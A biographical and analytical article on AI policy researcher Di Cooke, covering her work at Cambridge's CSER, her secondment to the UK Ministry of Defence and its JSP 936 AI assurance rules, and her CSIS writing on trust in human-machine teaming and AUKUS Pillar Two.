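# Di Cooke's career in AI policy: Cambridge, the UK Ministry of Defence and CSIS

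## Education, early work and the sequence of posts

Di Cooke, whom some institutions list as Diane Cooke, researches the risks and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in military and intelligence work. She also carries out open-source investigations and is writing a doctorate at King's College London that spans both fields. In June 2026 she was a non-resident adjunct fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, according to its staff page *Di Cooke*. Such fellows are formally affiliated with an institution but are not full-time staff.

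Cooke has spent much of her career at three research organisations, and for part of it she belonged to all three at once. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), she has worked in the part that deals with defence and security. CSIS (2022) gave its core mission as "advancing practical ideas to address the world's greatest challenges". The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is legally an American non-profit with a British subsidiary. Its page *Diane Cooke* lists her as an affiliate.

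The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a University of Cambridge centre that works to reduce the risk of human extinction or civilisational collapse. According to CSER's own history, the astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price set it up in 2012. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in 2015.

### Degrees and doctorate

Cooke took a joint BA in international relations and psychology at the University of St Andrews. Only one of her biographies, CSER's *Di Cooke*, mentions this first degree. In her staff biographies, she does not connect her psychology studies to her later research on whether people can recognise AI-generated media.

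Her MA, in intelligence and international security, is from King's College London. CSIS, CSER and GovAI all list it in the same words. The order of her education is clear, but none of them gives a year for either degree, so it is unclear how long she spent between university and her first policy post, or what she did in that time.

The doctorate is in the Department of War Studies at King's. Its subject, according to King's College London's *Diane Cooke*, is the intersection between open-source intelligence, "the digital threat landscape" and AI. The university gives no thesis title. It lists research interests that are wider than AI policy: strategic deception and how to counter it, counterintelligence, the effect of digital culture on security, and the "co-production of tech and securitization". That last phrase comes from science and technology studies and means, roughly, that new technologies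 and the habit of treating things as security threats shape each other.

Cooke had not finished her doctorate by the middle of 2026. King's listed her as a PhD candidate in March of that year. In late May the consultancy North Highland described her in *Di Cooke* as completing her thesis, and CSIS said much the same a month later. The venture capital firm Seedcamp had already described her as a doctoral candidate in February 2024, in the notes to its podcast *Di Cooke on the Societal and Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, so the doctorate has taken at least two years and four months. CSIS calls it a doctorate in "security studies", while CSER and King's refer to War Studies, probably because CSIS is naming the field rather than the department.

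### Open-source investigation

Cooke is an open-source intelligence (OSINT) researcher at King's College London's Centre for Science and Security Studies. *OSINT*, the university's description of the centre's work, defines the field as the collection and analysis of public information to draw intelligence conclusions. People at the centre analyse trade and social media, and investigate the finances of weapons proliferators and of those who evade international sanctions. Journalists and activists use similar methods, which make it possible, for example, to work out from a desk in New York who bombed hospitals in Syria, or to track weapons in a South Sudanese community.

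Those two cases come from CSIS's *Book Event* (2023), the announcement of a panel that Cooke moderated on 24 April 2023 for the book *Open Source Investigations in the Age of Google*. The speakers were Hans Kristensen, who directs the Nuclear Information Project at the Federation of American Scientists; Christiaan Triebert of the *New York Times* visual investigations team; and Henrietta Wilson, an arms-control analyst at SOAS University of London and King's. The announcement is good evidence that Cooke moved among serious practitioners, but not that she carried out an investigation of her own.

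The only public record of Cooke's investigative work is in her biographies. CSIS credits her with investigations "on international security matters" and with having trained governments and nonprofit organisations in investigative analysis. King's College London adds private companies to those she has trained or collaborated with, and CSER describes both private and government-led work and consultation. The three accounts agree, but this is weaker evidence than it might be, since institutions often take such text from the person it describes. None of them names a case, a client, a course or a date. Confidentiality could easily account for this, and the claims are ordinary for someone in her position, but an outsider can't currently check them.

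Generative AI affects this practice fairly directly, because open-source investigators work from material that strangers have posted, and AI makes it easy to post convincing fakes. Cooke (2025) gives an example in *Fighting Fakes and Liars' Dividends*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In May 2023, someone posted a synthetic image on X as a real photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon. It spread widely enough to cause a brief dip in the US stock market before the authorities debunked it.

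The memo also describes the reverse problem, the "liar's dividend" of its title, in which people dismiss genuine material as AI-generated and anyone with something to hide can exploit the doubt. Cooke was writing about the American public, but this problem seems at least as bad for investigators, because a finding based on a real video will convince few people if they no longer trust videos. Her remedy was mostly technical. She wanted the US government's standards institute to expand research on tools that detect synthetic content, label it, or record where a file came from.

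### How she came to AI governance

Neither Cooke's biographies nor the published notes to her podcast interviews explain why she took up AI governance. The notes only list topics. Seedcamp's range from existential risk and national security to the uses and misuses of AI in open-source work. Those for CSIS's *Promoting the Responsible Use of Synthetic Media* (May 2023) cover digital literacy training, platform accountability and regulation. In CSIS's *The Murky World of Deepfakes* (2024), she discussed weaponised synthetic media and which countermeasures should come first.

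The two subjects are closely related and her doctorate covers both, so the move is easy to understand. But this doesn't explain why she made it or show which interest came first.

### The posts and their dates

Some of her posts overlap. The table below lists the titles that various organisations have given her, in date order. Events and podcasts are listed by publication date. Staff pages are undated, so the table uses the date of a stored copy, which shows when a title was on display, not when the post began. The FAS entries come from its author biography, *Di Cooke*.

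| Date | Source | Titles given |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | CSIS, event announcement | Visiting fellow, International Security Program |
| 10 May 2023 | CSIS, podcast | Visiting fellow in the text; "Horizon Fellow" in the label |
| 23 February 2024 | Seedcamp, podcast | AI Fellow at CSIS; research affiliate at CSER; doctoral candidate |
| 15 May 2024 | CSIS, podcast | Horizon Fellow |
| 23 November 2024 (copy) | CSER | Research affiliate at CSER and at GovAI; visiting fellow at CSIS; doctoral candidate |
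| 18 January 2025 (copy) | FAS | Non-resident fellow, Defense and Security Department, CSIS |
| March 2026 (copy) | CSIS, label on the 2023 event | "Former Horizon Fellow" |
| 14 March 2026 (copy) | King's College London | PhD candidate; OSINT researcher |
| 27 May 2026 (copy) | North Highland | Non-resident fellow, International Security Program, CSIS; research affiliate, Centre for the Study of Intelligence, King's |
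| 23 June 2026 (copy) | GovAI | Affiliate at GovAI; visiting fellow at CSIS |
| 25 June 2026 (copy) | CSIS | Non-resident adjunct fellow, Intelligence, National Security, and Technology Program; affiliate at GovAI |
| 1 September 2026 (copy) | FAS | Same as in January 2025 |

CSER's November 2024 entry shows the overlap most clearly, listing her at Cambridge, GovAI and CSIS at the same time, alongside her doctorate. Seedcamp had listed both the CSER and CSIS posts nine months earlier. The CSER entry also describes her secondment to the UK Ministry of Defence in the past tense, so it had ended by then. The dates therefore don't support a sequence of Cambridge, then the ministry, then Washington.

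"Visiting fellow", "Horizon Fellow" and probably "AI Fellow" seem to be names for the same post. CSIS used both "visiting fellow" and "Horizon Fellow" for the same podcast guest in May 2023. Horizon is a US programme that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks, and a host think tank may well add its own title.

The running text is a better guide to Cooke's post at the time than that podcast's label, because CSIS evidently revises the labels beside people's photographs long after publication. Its 2023 announcement of her as a current visiting fellow labels her a "Former Horizon Fellow", which she can't have been that day. In July 2026, the label on the May 2024 podcast listed her as a non-resident adjunct fellow, while the text described her as a Horizon Fellow.

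Going by the dated texts, Cooke became non-resident between 15 May 2024, when CSIS was still introducing her as a Horizon Fellow, and 18 January 2025, when FAS used the new title. CSER listed her as a "visiting fellow" in November 2024. That would narrow the range to a couple of months, but only if CSER's page was up to date, and research centres often don't keep their pages current.

The sources also conflict on her non-resident fellowship. FAS listed her as a current non-resident fellow from January 2025, yet CSIS's label of March 2026 gave her only a former title. CSIS may not have updated the label, or the fellowship may have lapsed for a while and the adjunct post been a new appointment in the spring of 2026. The first explanation seems more likely, given how untidy these labels are.

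Several of the biographies are out of date. In June 2026, GovAI still listed her as a CSIS visiting fellow, but a copy of CSIS's own page from two days later lists her as a non-resident adjunct fellow. Her GovAI affiliation seems current, since CSIS lists it too, although GovAI shows none of her publications. The FAS biography has not changed since the day after her memo came out, which suggests it was written for the memo. North Highland heads its entry "AI Fellow", then calls her a non-resident fellow, and gives her no role at the firm itself. Where these biographies disagree about her position at CSIS, it makes sense to follow CSIS's staff page.

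Most of the start dates are missing. The earliest dated text that gives her a CSIS title is the event announcement of April 2023. She may have arrived somewhat earlier, because her staff page lists an article she wrote with Courtney Stiles Herdt and John Christianson for the defence outlet *War on the Rocks*, dated 8 March 2023. There is no public start date for her affiliation with CSER or GovAI, or for her research post at King's, and no end date for CSER. Her CSER affiliation has probably lapsed, since the 2026 biographies from CSIS, GovAI and North Highland all omit Cambridge, but a short biography can also omit a current post.

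The adjunct fellowship is the newest post in Cooke's latest biographies. The title is also more recent than any of the work CSIS lists under her name, the latest of which is *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a CSIS brief on synthetic media dated 1 November 2024.

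## Research at Cambridge and the secondment to the Ministry of Defence

At Cambridge, Cooke worked in AI FAR, the CSER team that researches risks from AI. According to CSER, she studied the early regulation of technologies like electricity, the governance of computing hardware, the ethical problems armed forces face when they start using AI, and AI in high-risk situations such as nuclear escalation. She also helped lead the organisation of meetings between defence officials and outsiders, and worked on the team's strategy.

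Her nuclear research became a book chapter in 2023, and her work on military ethics led to a joint commentary on the UK's defence AI strategy in June 2022. Neither CSER nor CSIS names a publication by her on electricity or computing hardware. This may mean little, because research teams often use such work internally or include it in a colleague's paper.

### Electricity, computing hardware and private dialogues

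Electricity is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. Like AI, it is useful for almost everything, so rules for one use leave most of the others untouched. Early attempts to regulate it might therefore help people writing the first rules for AI. CSER doesn't report what Cooke concluded. In the 2023 chapter, she and her co-authors wrote that earlier studies of electricity, biotechnology and cryptography "work by analogy" but leave open whether today's military AI could itself cause a catastrophe.

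Compute governance means steering AI by controlling the hardware needed to train and run it. Chips are easier to count and withhold than software, which anyone can copy. The chapter includes a similar idea, that the growing amount of hardware needed to train the leading systems could slow the spread of many kinds of military AI. CSER describes Cooke's subject as "potential" frameworks, so she was probably assessing proposals rather than rules already in force.

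The meetings were Track 1.5 dialogues, in which officials talk unofficially with outside experts. They brought together people from UK defence, industry and academia to discuss the risks of AI in defence. CSER gives no dates, participants or results. This is normal for such meetings, since officials speak more freely in private, but it means outsiders can't judge what the meetings achieved.

### The chapter on military AI and global catastrophe

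Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke wrote "Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk", chapter 10 of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), a book for CSER's tenth anniversary. There is no record of who wrote which part, so the argument can only be credited to all three.

They first defined a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. Under an earlier definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, 10,000 deaths might not count, while 10 million would. The three researchers picked a figure between these and admitted that any threshold is contestable. Their conclusion about autonomous weapons depends heavily on the threshold they chose.

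Lethal autonomous weapons can attack targets without a human operator. People usually fear that terrorists or states will use huge swarms of small armed drones. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke used Anthony Aguirre's estimate that such drones might cost $100 each. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. A single Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs $48.5 million. They thought swarms were somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but easier to obtain because drones don't require fissile material.

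Their stronger objection was that there would be too few drones. By Aguirre's calculation, killing a million people would take two million drones. In 2019 the defence publisher Janes forecast that buyers worldwide would acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones over the next decade, but only about 2,000 attack drones. The authors concluded that autonomous weapons alone were unlikely to cross their threshold in the near term. They allowed for exceptions, such as drones carrying biological agents or a government using drones for genocide.

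This is the most dated part of the chapter. The Janes forecast came before the mass use of cheap attack drones in Ukraine, and the chapter conceded that attacks on a catastrophic scale could become possible if the whole consumer drone industry, which was already selling about five million drones a year in 2020, switched to weapons. The conclusion may still hold, since a swarm has to reach its victims as well as be built, but the production figures now give it little support.

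Nuclear weapons easily meet the threshold. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people, and scientists had not yet studied how the smoke would affect harvests. AI therefore matters here if it makes nuclear war more likely, even if it doesn't kill anyone directly.

The paper examined ways this could happen in and around nuclear command, control and communications. The term covers warning sensors, communication links and weapons, as well as the people who order a strike or prevent an unauthorised one. Following a typology by James Johnson, the paper distinguished intentional escalation, in which a state strikes because it expects to gain, from three unintentional kinds. In inadvertent escalation, leaders act on wrong information. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes two nuclear states into fighting. In accidental escalation, combined human and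 machine failures lead to a launch without a properly informed decision.

They then described six routes from AI to nuclear war:

1. A state lets AI authorise launches or draw up target lists. A false alarm could then lead to a launch before any person steps in. The authors found few states interested in this, but the Soviet Union came close with Perimeter. Once switched on in a crisis, it would launch the arsenal semi-automatically if its sensors detected an attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin.
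2. AI speeds up a conflict, and leaders have less time to check a warning. This can happen even if nobody has deployed the AI, because leaders who believe that the enemy has a faster system may rush.
3. AI fails in something that nuclear forces depend on, such as the power grid or a computer system that supplies intelligence, and the fault spreads.
4. AI-generated disinformation confuses leaders during a crisis. A third party could use it to set two nuclear states against each other.
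5. Attackers use AI to break into command systems. The victim may not know who did it. It may also mistake an attack on conventional equipment for an attack on its nuclear forces, if the two share that equipment.
6. AI makes hidden weapons easier to find. Cheap naval drones might track the submarines that a state relies on for retaliation, and a rival might then decide that a first strike could work. The state with the submarines could fear exactly that and fire first.

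A false alarm in 1983 illustrates the first two routes. A Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five incoming American missiles. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes how the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it unlikely that the United States would attack with only five, knew that the system was new, and did not report an attack. An automated launch system would have had no officer to question the warning, and in a faster crisis Petrov might not have had time to question it.

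The chapter presents its six routes as hypothetical and gives no probability for any of them. It is useful for showing where to look, but a defence ministry can't use it to decide which route to worry about most.

### Can AI also reduce nuclear risk?

The list can fairly be criticised for including only routes to more danger. In February 2026 FAS brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), records that participants rejected a simple choice between being for or against AI. They argued that the risk depended on the use and that some uses could make nuclear forces safer. FAS's examples include maintenance, help with verification, and the search for weaknesses that a hacker might exploit. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also credits AI with improving strategic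 warning, while noting that it brings new vulnerabilities.

The most ambitious version of this case is that AI could give leaders more time by making sense of warning data sooner. According to *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), experts at an earlier FAS workshop warned that quick analysis might encourage quick decisions, so the time gained could be lost. They also noted that governments can gain time without AI. A panellist at the 2026 meeting added that slowness is itself useful in a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk.

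The complaint is right about maintenance and similar work, where people have time to check the output. It is much weaker for advice to leaders during a crisis, which is where several of the chapter's routes end. The question is also practical now, because participants in the 2025 workshop said that AI was already in parts of nuclear command, mainly early warning and signals processing, and they knew of no agreed US guidance for judging further uses.

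Four of the five major nuclear powers have promised that humans will control nuclear decisions. Britain's Submarine Delivery Agency repeated the British promise in May 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024). This promise mostly deals with the first route, because a prime minister who keeps full control can still act on a false warning or a forged message.

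### From outside adviser to secondee

The June 2022 commentary *The UK Defence AI Strategy* is the earliest dated record of Cooke's work with the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD). Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues wrote that they had commented on drafts of the strategy and were working with the ministry on how to reduce the risks of military AI. The seven signatories came from CSER, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank.

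They welcomed the strategy but doubted that the ministry's existing safety rules would be enough for AI, because engineers can't test learning systems the way they test ordinary software. They wanted the ministry to deploy AI more patiently where it lacked good tests, set some red lines in advance, and appoint a panel on extreme risks.

Cooke also worked at the ministry on secondment, though CSER does not give the dates. It says that she supported "strategic-level AI policy" and built the guidance materials on assurance to help the ministry put its AI ethical principles into practice.

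The ministry had set out those principles in *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022), which came out with the strategy. It developed them with the government's data ethics centre, as the centre explained under its later name in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). There are five:

- Human-centricity: teams must consider a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life.
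- Responsibility: it must be clear which people answer for the system and how they control it.
- Understanding: the people who work with the system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must act early to reduce the risk of unintended bias and harm.
- Reliability: the system must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure".

Few people would object to any of these, partly because they leave so much open. A project team can't tell from the word "reliable" what to test or when to stop. Assurance fills that gap. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) defines it as gathering evidence and "structuring it into a logical argument" so that decision makers know how much confidence to place in a system. An assurance framework sets out what a team has to show at each stage of a project and who checks it.

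### What JSP 936 requires

The main rules are in JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication that the ministry issued internally by May 2024 and made public that November as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They apply to everything from targeting aids to personnel software, except low-risk uses of ordinary office tools. Every project must begin with an ethical risk assessment and repeat it after any change that could alter the risk. Each large defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence.

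A project's risk rating determines who has to approve it. Projects rated "critical" or "severe" go to that same civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers. Those rated "major" go to a department-wide body such as the investment committee, and the rest stay within the organisation. Teams base the rating on residual risk, which is the risk left if all the safeguards work as intended. This is sensible in principle, but a team that trusts its safeguards too much can end up with less scrutiny.

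Suppose, for example, that a team is buying software to find military vehicles in drone footage. Under JSP 936, the principle of reliability turns into roughly the following work:

1. The team defines the conditions in which the software has to perform, such as the camera, terrain, weather and light.
2. It sets a performance target for those conditions. If human analysts now find nine vehicles in ten, the team might require the software to do at least as well.
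3. It keeps separate images for training the software, for testing it during development, and for a final check by a separate team. Otherwise the software could score well simply because it had already seen the answers.
4. It tests the software across all the conditions, including awkward cases such as a vehicle half under trees. It must also show that the software behaves safely outside them. In snow, for instance, that might mean passing the image to a person instead of guessing.
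5. It works out how the software could fail and how an enemy could fool it, then reports any weakness it can't remove to the person who owns the risk.
6. Once the software is in use, someone monitors it. If the team retrains it, they test the old abilities as well as the new ones, because a model can lose one skill while it learns another.

By the end, the team has a file of definitions, targets, test results and known weaknesses, any of which a reviewer can challenge. The ministry has also produced assurance questions for each stage of a project, but it released them only internally. As an invented example, a reviewer at the third step might ask who collected the final set of images and whether the developers ever had access to them.

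Under JSP 936, the people who own the risk judge whether the evidence is good enough for each use, and there is no general standard. A single standard would hardly suit both a weapon and a payroll system, but without one, two officers could disagree about the same evidence.

Putting this into practice has been slow. In August 2023, more than a year after the principles came out, the campaign group Drone Wars UK complained in *Military AI* (2023) that the ministry's ethical guidelines were still drafts. By October 2025, according to *Laying the Groundwork*, 17 organisations had appointed their senior officers and over half had introduced ethics guidance and training, but all of them were short of qualified people. The rules may also change soon, as the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) show officials discussing an update to the policy that December.

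### Did Cooke write the framework, and did it inform JSP 936?

CSIS says that Cooke "authored the Responsible AI Assurance Framework" at the ministry and that the framework has since informed UK defence AI policy, including JSP 936. MOD documents confirm part of this.

JSP 936 and *Laying the Groundwork* confirm that something very like the framework exists. JSP 936 mentions the assurance questions, and *Laying the Groundwork* refers to a "centrally developed AI Assurance Framework" that some defence organisations adapt to their own needs. Neither uses the full title that CSIS gives, so they probably describe the same framework, but this isn't certain.

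Neither document names Cooke, but this is only weak evidence against her authorship, because neither names anyone else who drafted the material. CSER's account of the secondment supports CSIS's, although both may come from Cooke herself. The 2022 commentary is better evidence in one respect, because it shows her working with the ministry on this problem at about the right time. It is reasonable to believe she wrote the framework, or at least a first version of it.

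The claim about influence is harder to check, and the dates complicate it. In April 2023 officials showed the ethics panel a draft policy they described as an "idealised end state", according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). The ministry redacted the draft's title, but it later introduced JSP 936 as an "ideal end state", so the draft was probably an early version of it. According to the September minutes, the data ethics centre recommended that the ministry develop more guidance, perhaps including "an AI Assurance Framework". The framework was evidently not in general use by then, although Cooke had held a post at CSIS since at least April.

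Perhaps she wrote it before she left for Washington and the ministry was slow to release it, or the secondment overlapped with her CSIS post. In either case, it could have informed JSP 936, which the ministry didn't issue, even internally, until 2024. But if the main text of JSP 936 was already in draft by April 2023, her work may have had more effect on the accompanying guidance.

JSP 936 clearly departs on one point from what Cooke and her colleagues recommended in 2022, which was to set some red lines in advance. The ministry replied, in effect, that it could not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. Drone Wars UK obtained the panel's papers through a freedom of information request, and a similar request for the framework and the early drafts of JSP 936 would probably show how much of her work the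 ministry kept.

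## Work at CSIS on military AI and cooperation between allies

By March 2023, Cooke had finished her secondment and become a visiting fellow at CSIS, according to the author note to Christianson, Cooke and Herdt's *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023). This makes it more likely that she wrote the assurance framework before leaving for Washington and that the ministry was slow to release it.

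### The Horizon fellowship

Cooke joined CSIS through a fellowship programme that brings people who understand AI and biotechnology into US policy work. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, lists her among the 15 fellows of the 2022 cohort, with CSIS as her host. The programme was then named after the foundation. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran it, later turned it into an independent non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which is why CSIS calls her a Horizon Fellow.

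Open Philanthropy closed applications for that cohort in September 2021. It sought people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI, biotechnology and similar technologies on society, and didn't require policy experience. Fellows could go to a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. Those bound for think tanks trained part-time for eight weeks and then had two months to find a host. Most placements lasted a year and could be extended to two. The foundation expected placements to begin in spring or summer 2022, so a two-year stay would fit with CSIS still introducing Cooke as a Horizon Fellow in May 2024.

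Open Philanthropy spent $2,869,940 on the cohort's fellows, some of their hosts and the cost of running the programme. It paid some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner organisation, but doesn't say how it paid Cooke. The model has changed little since. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for 2027, which lists a base salary of $130,000 for mid-level fellows. Horizon pays the fellows, but their hosts direct their work.

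The funding has drawn criticism. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, written for *Fortune*, Lazzaro (2023) relayed critics' fears that the fellows' network would shift Congress's attention towards AI's long-term risks and away from rules that would bind technology companies sooner. Many of Politico's sources also saw a conflict of interest, and Lazzaro pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight also objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder had an interest.

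Zwetsloot replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had run the programme independently from the start, that it took no policy positions, and that it refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Fellows and their hosts decided what to work on.

This is a good answer to the charge that donors tell fellows what to say. It is less convincing on selection, because a funder who asks for people interested in the long-term effects of AI will tend to get them without telling them what to say.

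None of this coverage mentions Cooke. The criticism is of the programme, mainly its fellows in government, while she worked at a think tank. The two pieces she co-wrote there in March and July 2023 are about how armed forces should use AI and share it with allies, a different subject from the long-term risks that worried the critics.

### How much to trust a machine

Cooke wrote the March 2023 article for *War on the Rocks* with two military fellows at CSIS: John Christianson, a US Air Force colonel, and Courtney Stiles Herdt, a navy helicopter pilot. The outlet lists Christianson first and CSIS lists Cooke first, so the order of names doesn't show who did what. The article is about human-machine teaming, in which people and automated systems share a task and each relies on the other's output.

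Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a system about as much as its performance deserves. Researchers generally associate overtrust with relying on a system too much and undertrust with using it too little, according to Collins and Juvina (2021) in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, although their title suggests that they allow for exceptions.

In an invented example, software identifies ships correctly 95 times in 100 in clear weather but only 60 times in 100 in fog. A sailor who always accepts its answer trusts it too much in fog, while one who rechecks every answer on a clear day trusts it too little and loses time the ship may need. No fixed level of trust is right for both conditions, so the crew needs to know when the software is less accurate.

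Christianson and colleagues noted that 82 per cent of Americans in a Pew survey were at least as wary of AI as they were excited about it, yet people readily give websites their personal information and take risks in automated cars that the manufacturers warn against. They attributed this inconsistency partly to automation bias, the tendency to favour information from an automated system over information from other sources. They thought the danger was greater with AI because its workings are opaque and people often misunderstand what it can do.

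They also blamed behavioural adaptation, in which people take more risks once they believe a technology keeps them safe. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, go faster and follow other cars more closely. The economist Sam Peltzman had found that car safety measures did not reduce the death rate, and suggested that drivers cancelled out the benefit by driving more dangerously. They acknowledged that later research found a less clear relationship.

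They gave undertrust only a few lines. They wrote that operators have many reasons for not letting AI do tasks for them, and that this is unsurprising given the public's suspicion of AI. They didn't describe a failure caused by undertrust, but Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes how soldiers who distrust a system may take longer to approve targets, a delay that can affect the outcome of a war.

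The article's most detailed case is the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing moved the engines on an existing aircraft to save fuel, which changed how it flew. Selling it as a new aircraft would have required a lot of expensive pilot training, so Boeing added software that made it handle like the older model. Flight-control software had been reliable before, and Boeing pressed the regulator to certify the plane despite some problems in testing.

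The software used a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When it received false readings, it put the plane into repeated dives, and the pilots struggled to regain control. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed a few months later, killing everyone on board. Regulators grounded the fleet for 20 months, which cost Boeing over $20 billion.

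The Boeing case is an imperfect example of the article's argument. The software wasn't true AI, as the article acknowledges, and the pilots were fighting it, not trusting it. Boeing trusted its software too much, and the regulator trusted Boeing too much. The article's Tesla drivers, some of whom were asleep with Autopilot on, are a better example of overtrust by the person at the controls. But the Boeing case may be more useful to a defence ministry, because training operators does little good if officials approve the system too easily.

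The authors had three remedies:

- Armed forces should teach operators what the AI can and can't do, and also how people come to trust machines too much. Operators who know about behavioural adaptation are more likely to notice it in themselves.
- Designers should plan for how people really behave, and commanders should monitor the operators as well as the AI. Air forces already assess their aircrew continually. Some cars use cameras to check that drivers are paying attention, though the authors accepted that video wouldn't suit every military task.
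- Armed forces should introduce AI in stages, starting in training. The authors praised the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which planned to use machine learning first to speed up the reprogramming of aircraft software, a job that can take several years. Christianson was about to become the wing's vice commander, as the author note discloses, so he was hardly a neutral judge.

The article recommends repeated practice to give operators confidence in AI, but its account of behavioural adaptation suggests that people will stop checking a system that nearly always works in training. Instructors would probably have to stage failures, and the article doesn't discuss how.

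### AUKUS Pillar Two

In July 2023, Cooke, Christianson and Sean Monaghan, another visiting fellow, wrote *AUKUS Pillar Two*, a CSIS policy brief on how close allies could share military technology. AUKUS is a security pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Its better-known Pillar One is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar Two is joint work on other advanced military capabilities.

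Pillar Two had at least eight working groups in May 2024, according to Nicastro's (2024) background paper for Congress, *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*. Six covered technologies: undersea systems, quantum technology, AI and autonomy, cyber, electronic warfare, and hypersonic weapons and defences against them. The other two covered innovation and information sharing.

The brief predicted the quickest gains in command and control and in electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radio signals. It gave the example of Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where one laboratory reprogrammes electronic-warfare systems for British and Australian F-35 fighters and an American squadron does the same for American F-35s. US rules make it extremely difficult, if not impossible, for the two groups of engineers to work together. Similar rules stop Australian crews from repairing,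 refuelling or rearming American F-35s, so a base that hosts both air forces needs roughly twice the support staff and equipment.

They identified three main barriers. The first was that multinational defence projects are difficult, because governments worry that a partner will back out or gain more than they do. AUKUS members had unusually high trust in each other, but their goals for Pillar Two were vague and their defence industries were very unequal.

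The second obstacle was secrecy. American officials often mark material as closed to all foreigners by default, even when close allies need it. The paper proposed a new marking for material that all three countries could see, and a special visa to help skilled workers move between them. It also recommended that the countries agree on open software standards so that equipment from different suppliers could work together.

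The third barrier was US export control. Britain was spending at least half a billion dollars a year, nearly 1 per cent of its defence budget, on complying with US arms-trade rules. In one case a submarine couldn't dock for maintenance until the US State Department had approved a component. The paper welcomed the Biden administration's plan to approve many transfers to Britain and Australia in advance, and called for reform of the wider system.

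The brief's section on AI is the closest to Cooke's work at the ministry, although there is no record of who wrote it. According to the section, AI systems are harder to connect than ordinary software because engineers often can't tell why a model behaved as it did or where it will fail, and linking it to other systems makes its performance even harder to track.

For example, a British system might label a vehicle "hostile" at 60 per cent confidence, and an Australian system only at 90 per cent. An American officer who sees both labels on one map may trust them equally. The officer can judge how much to trust each label only if the three countries have agreed what it means.

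The authors therefore wanted the countries to align their plans for military AI while each was still developing its own. They suggested a working group on AI integration that would cut across the existing groups, and formal ways to consult military and industry experts who were already doing similar work.

By late 2026, Pillar Two had produced more cooperation and testing than finished equipment. Australia was due to test undersea warfare systems at an exercise in San Diego that October, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Government unveils AUKUS Pillar 2 payloads* (2026). In December, ASPI, an Australian think tank, warned in its brief *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) that successful experiments don't by themselves give armed forces new capabilities.

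The three governments have responded to some extent to the brief's complaint about export controls. The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* credits them with significant work on aligning their rules. The brief's concern about vague goals remains more relevant. A later CSIS report called the priority technologies "too broad and unfocused", as quoted in The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused* (2025). A working group on AI integration made technical sense in 2023, but it would have added to an agenda that many people now want to narrow.

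### Allies and rivals

AUKUS is cooperation between governments that already trust one another and want to remove controls among themselves so that they can compete better with China. In an agreement between rivals, such as a nuclear arms treaty, each side instead accepts limits on its own weapons and usually wants a way to check that the other is keeping to them.

GovAI gives one of Cooke's research interests as "the international control of powerful dual-use technologies". That sounds more like an agreement between rivals, although it could also include export controls, which allies use to try to keep a technology from everyone else. The AUKUS brief contains little on either kind of control. It mostly argued that American export rules were too strict towards allies, and it quoted a CSIS colleague who wanted to exempt basic research on AI and quantum technology.

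A government can share AI with its allies and still negotiate limits with its rivals, but the two interests can conflict over speed. In their 2023 chapter on global catastrophe, Cooke and her co-authors warned that leaders might rush if they believed an enemy had faster AI. The *War on the Rocks* article likewise told armed forces not to hurry AI into service for a perceived advantage. The AUKUS brief, by contrast, treats the technology race with China as a reason to move quickly. Early agreement on standards and testing might make moving quickly safer for the three allies, but it wouldn't give China any reason to slow down.

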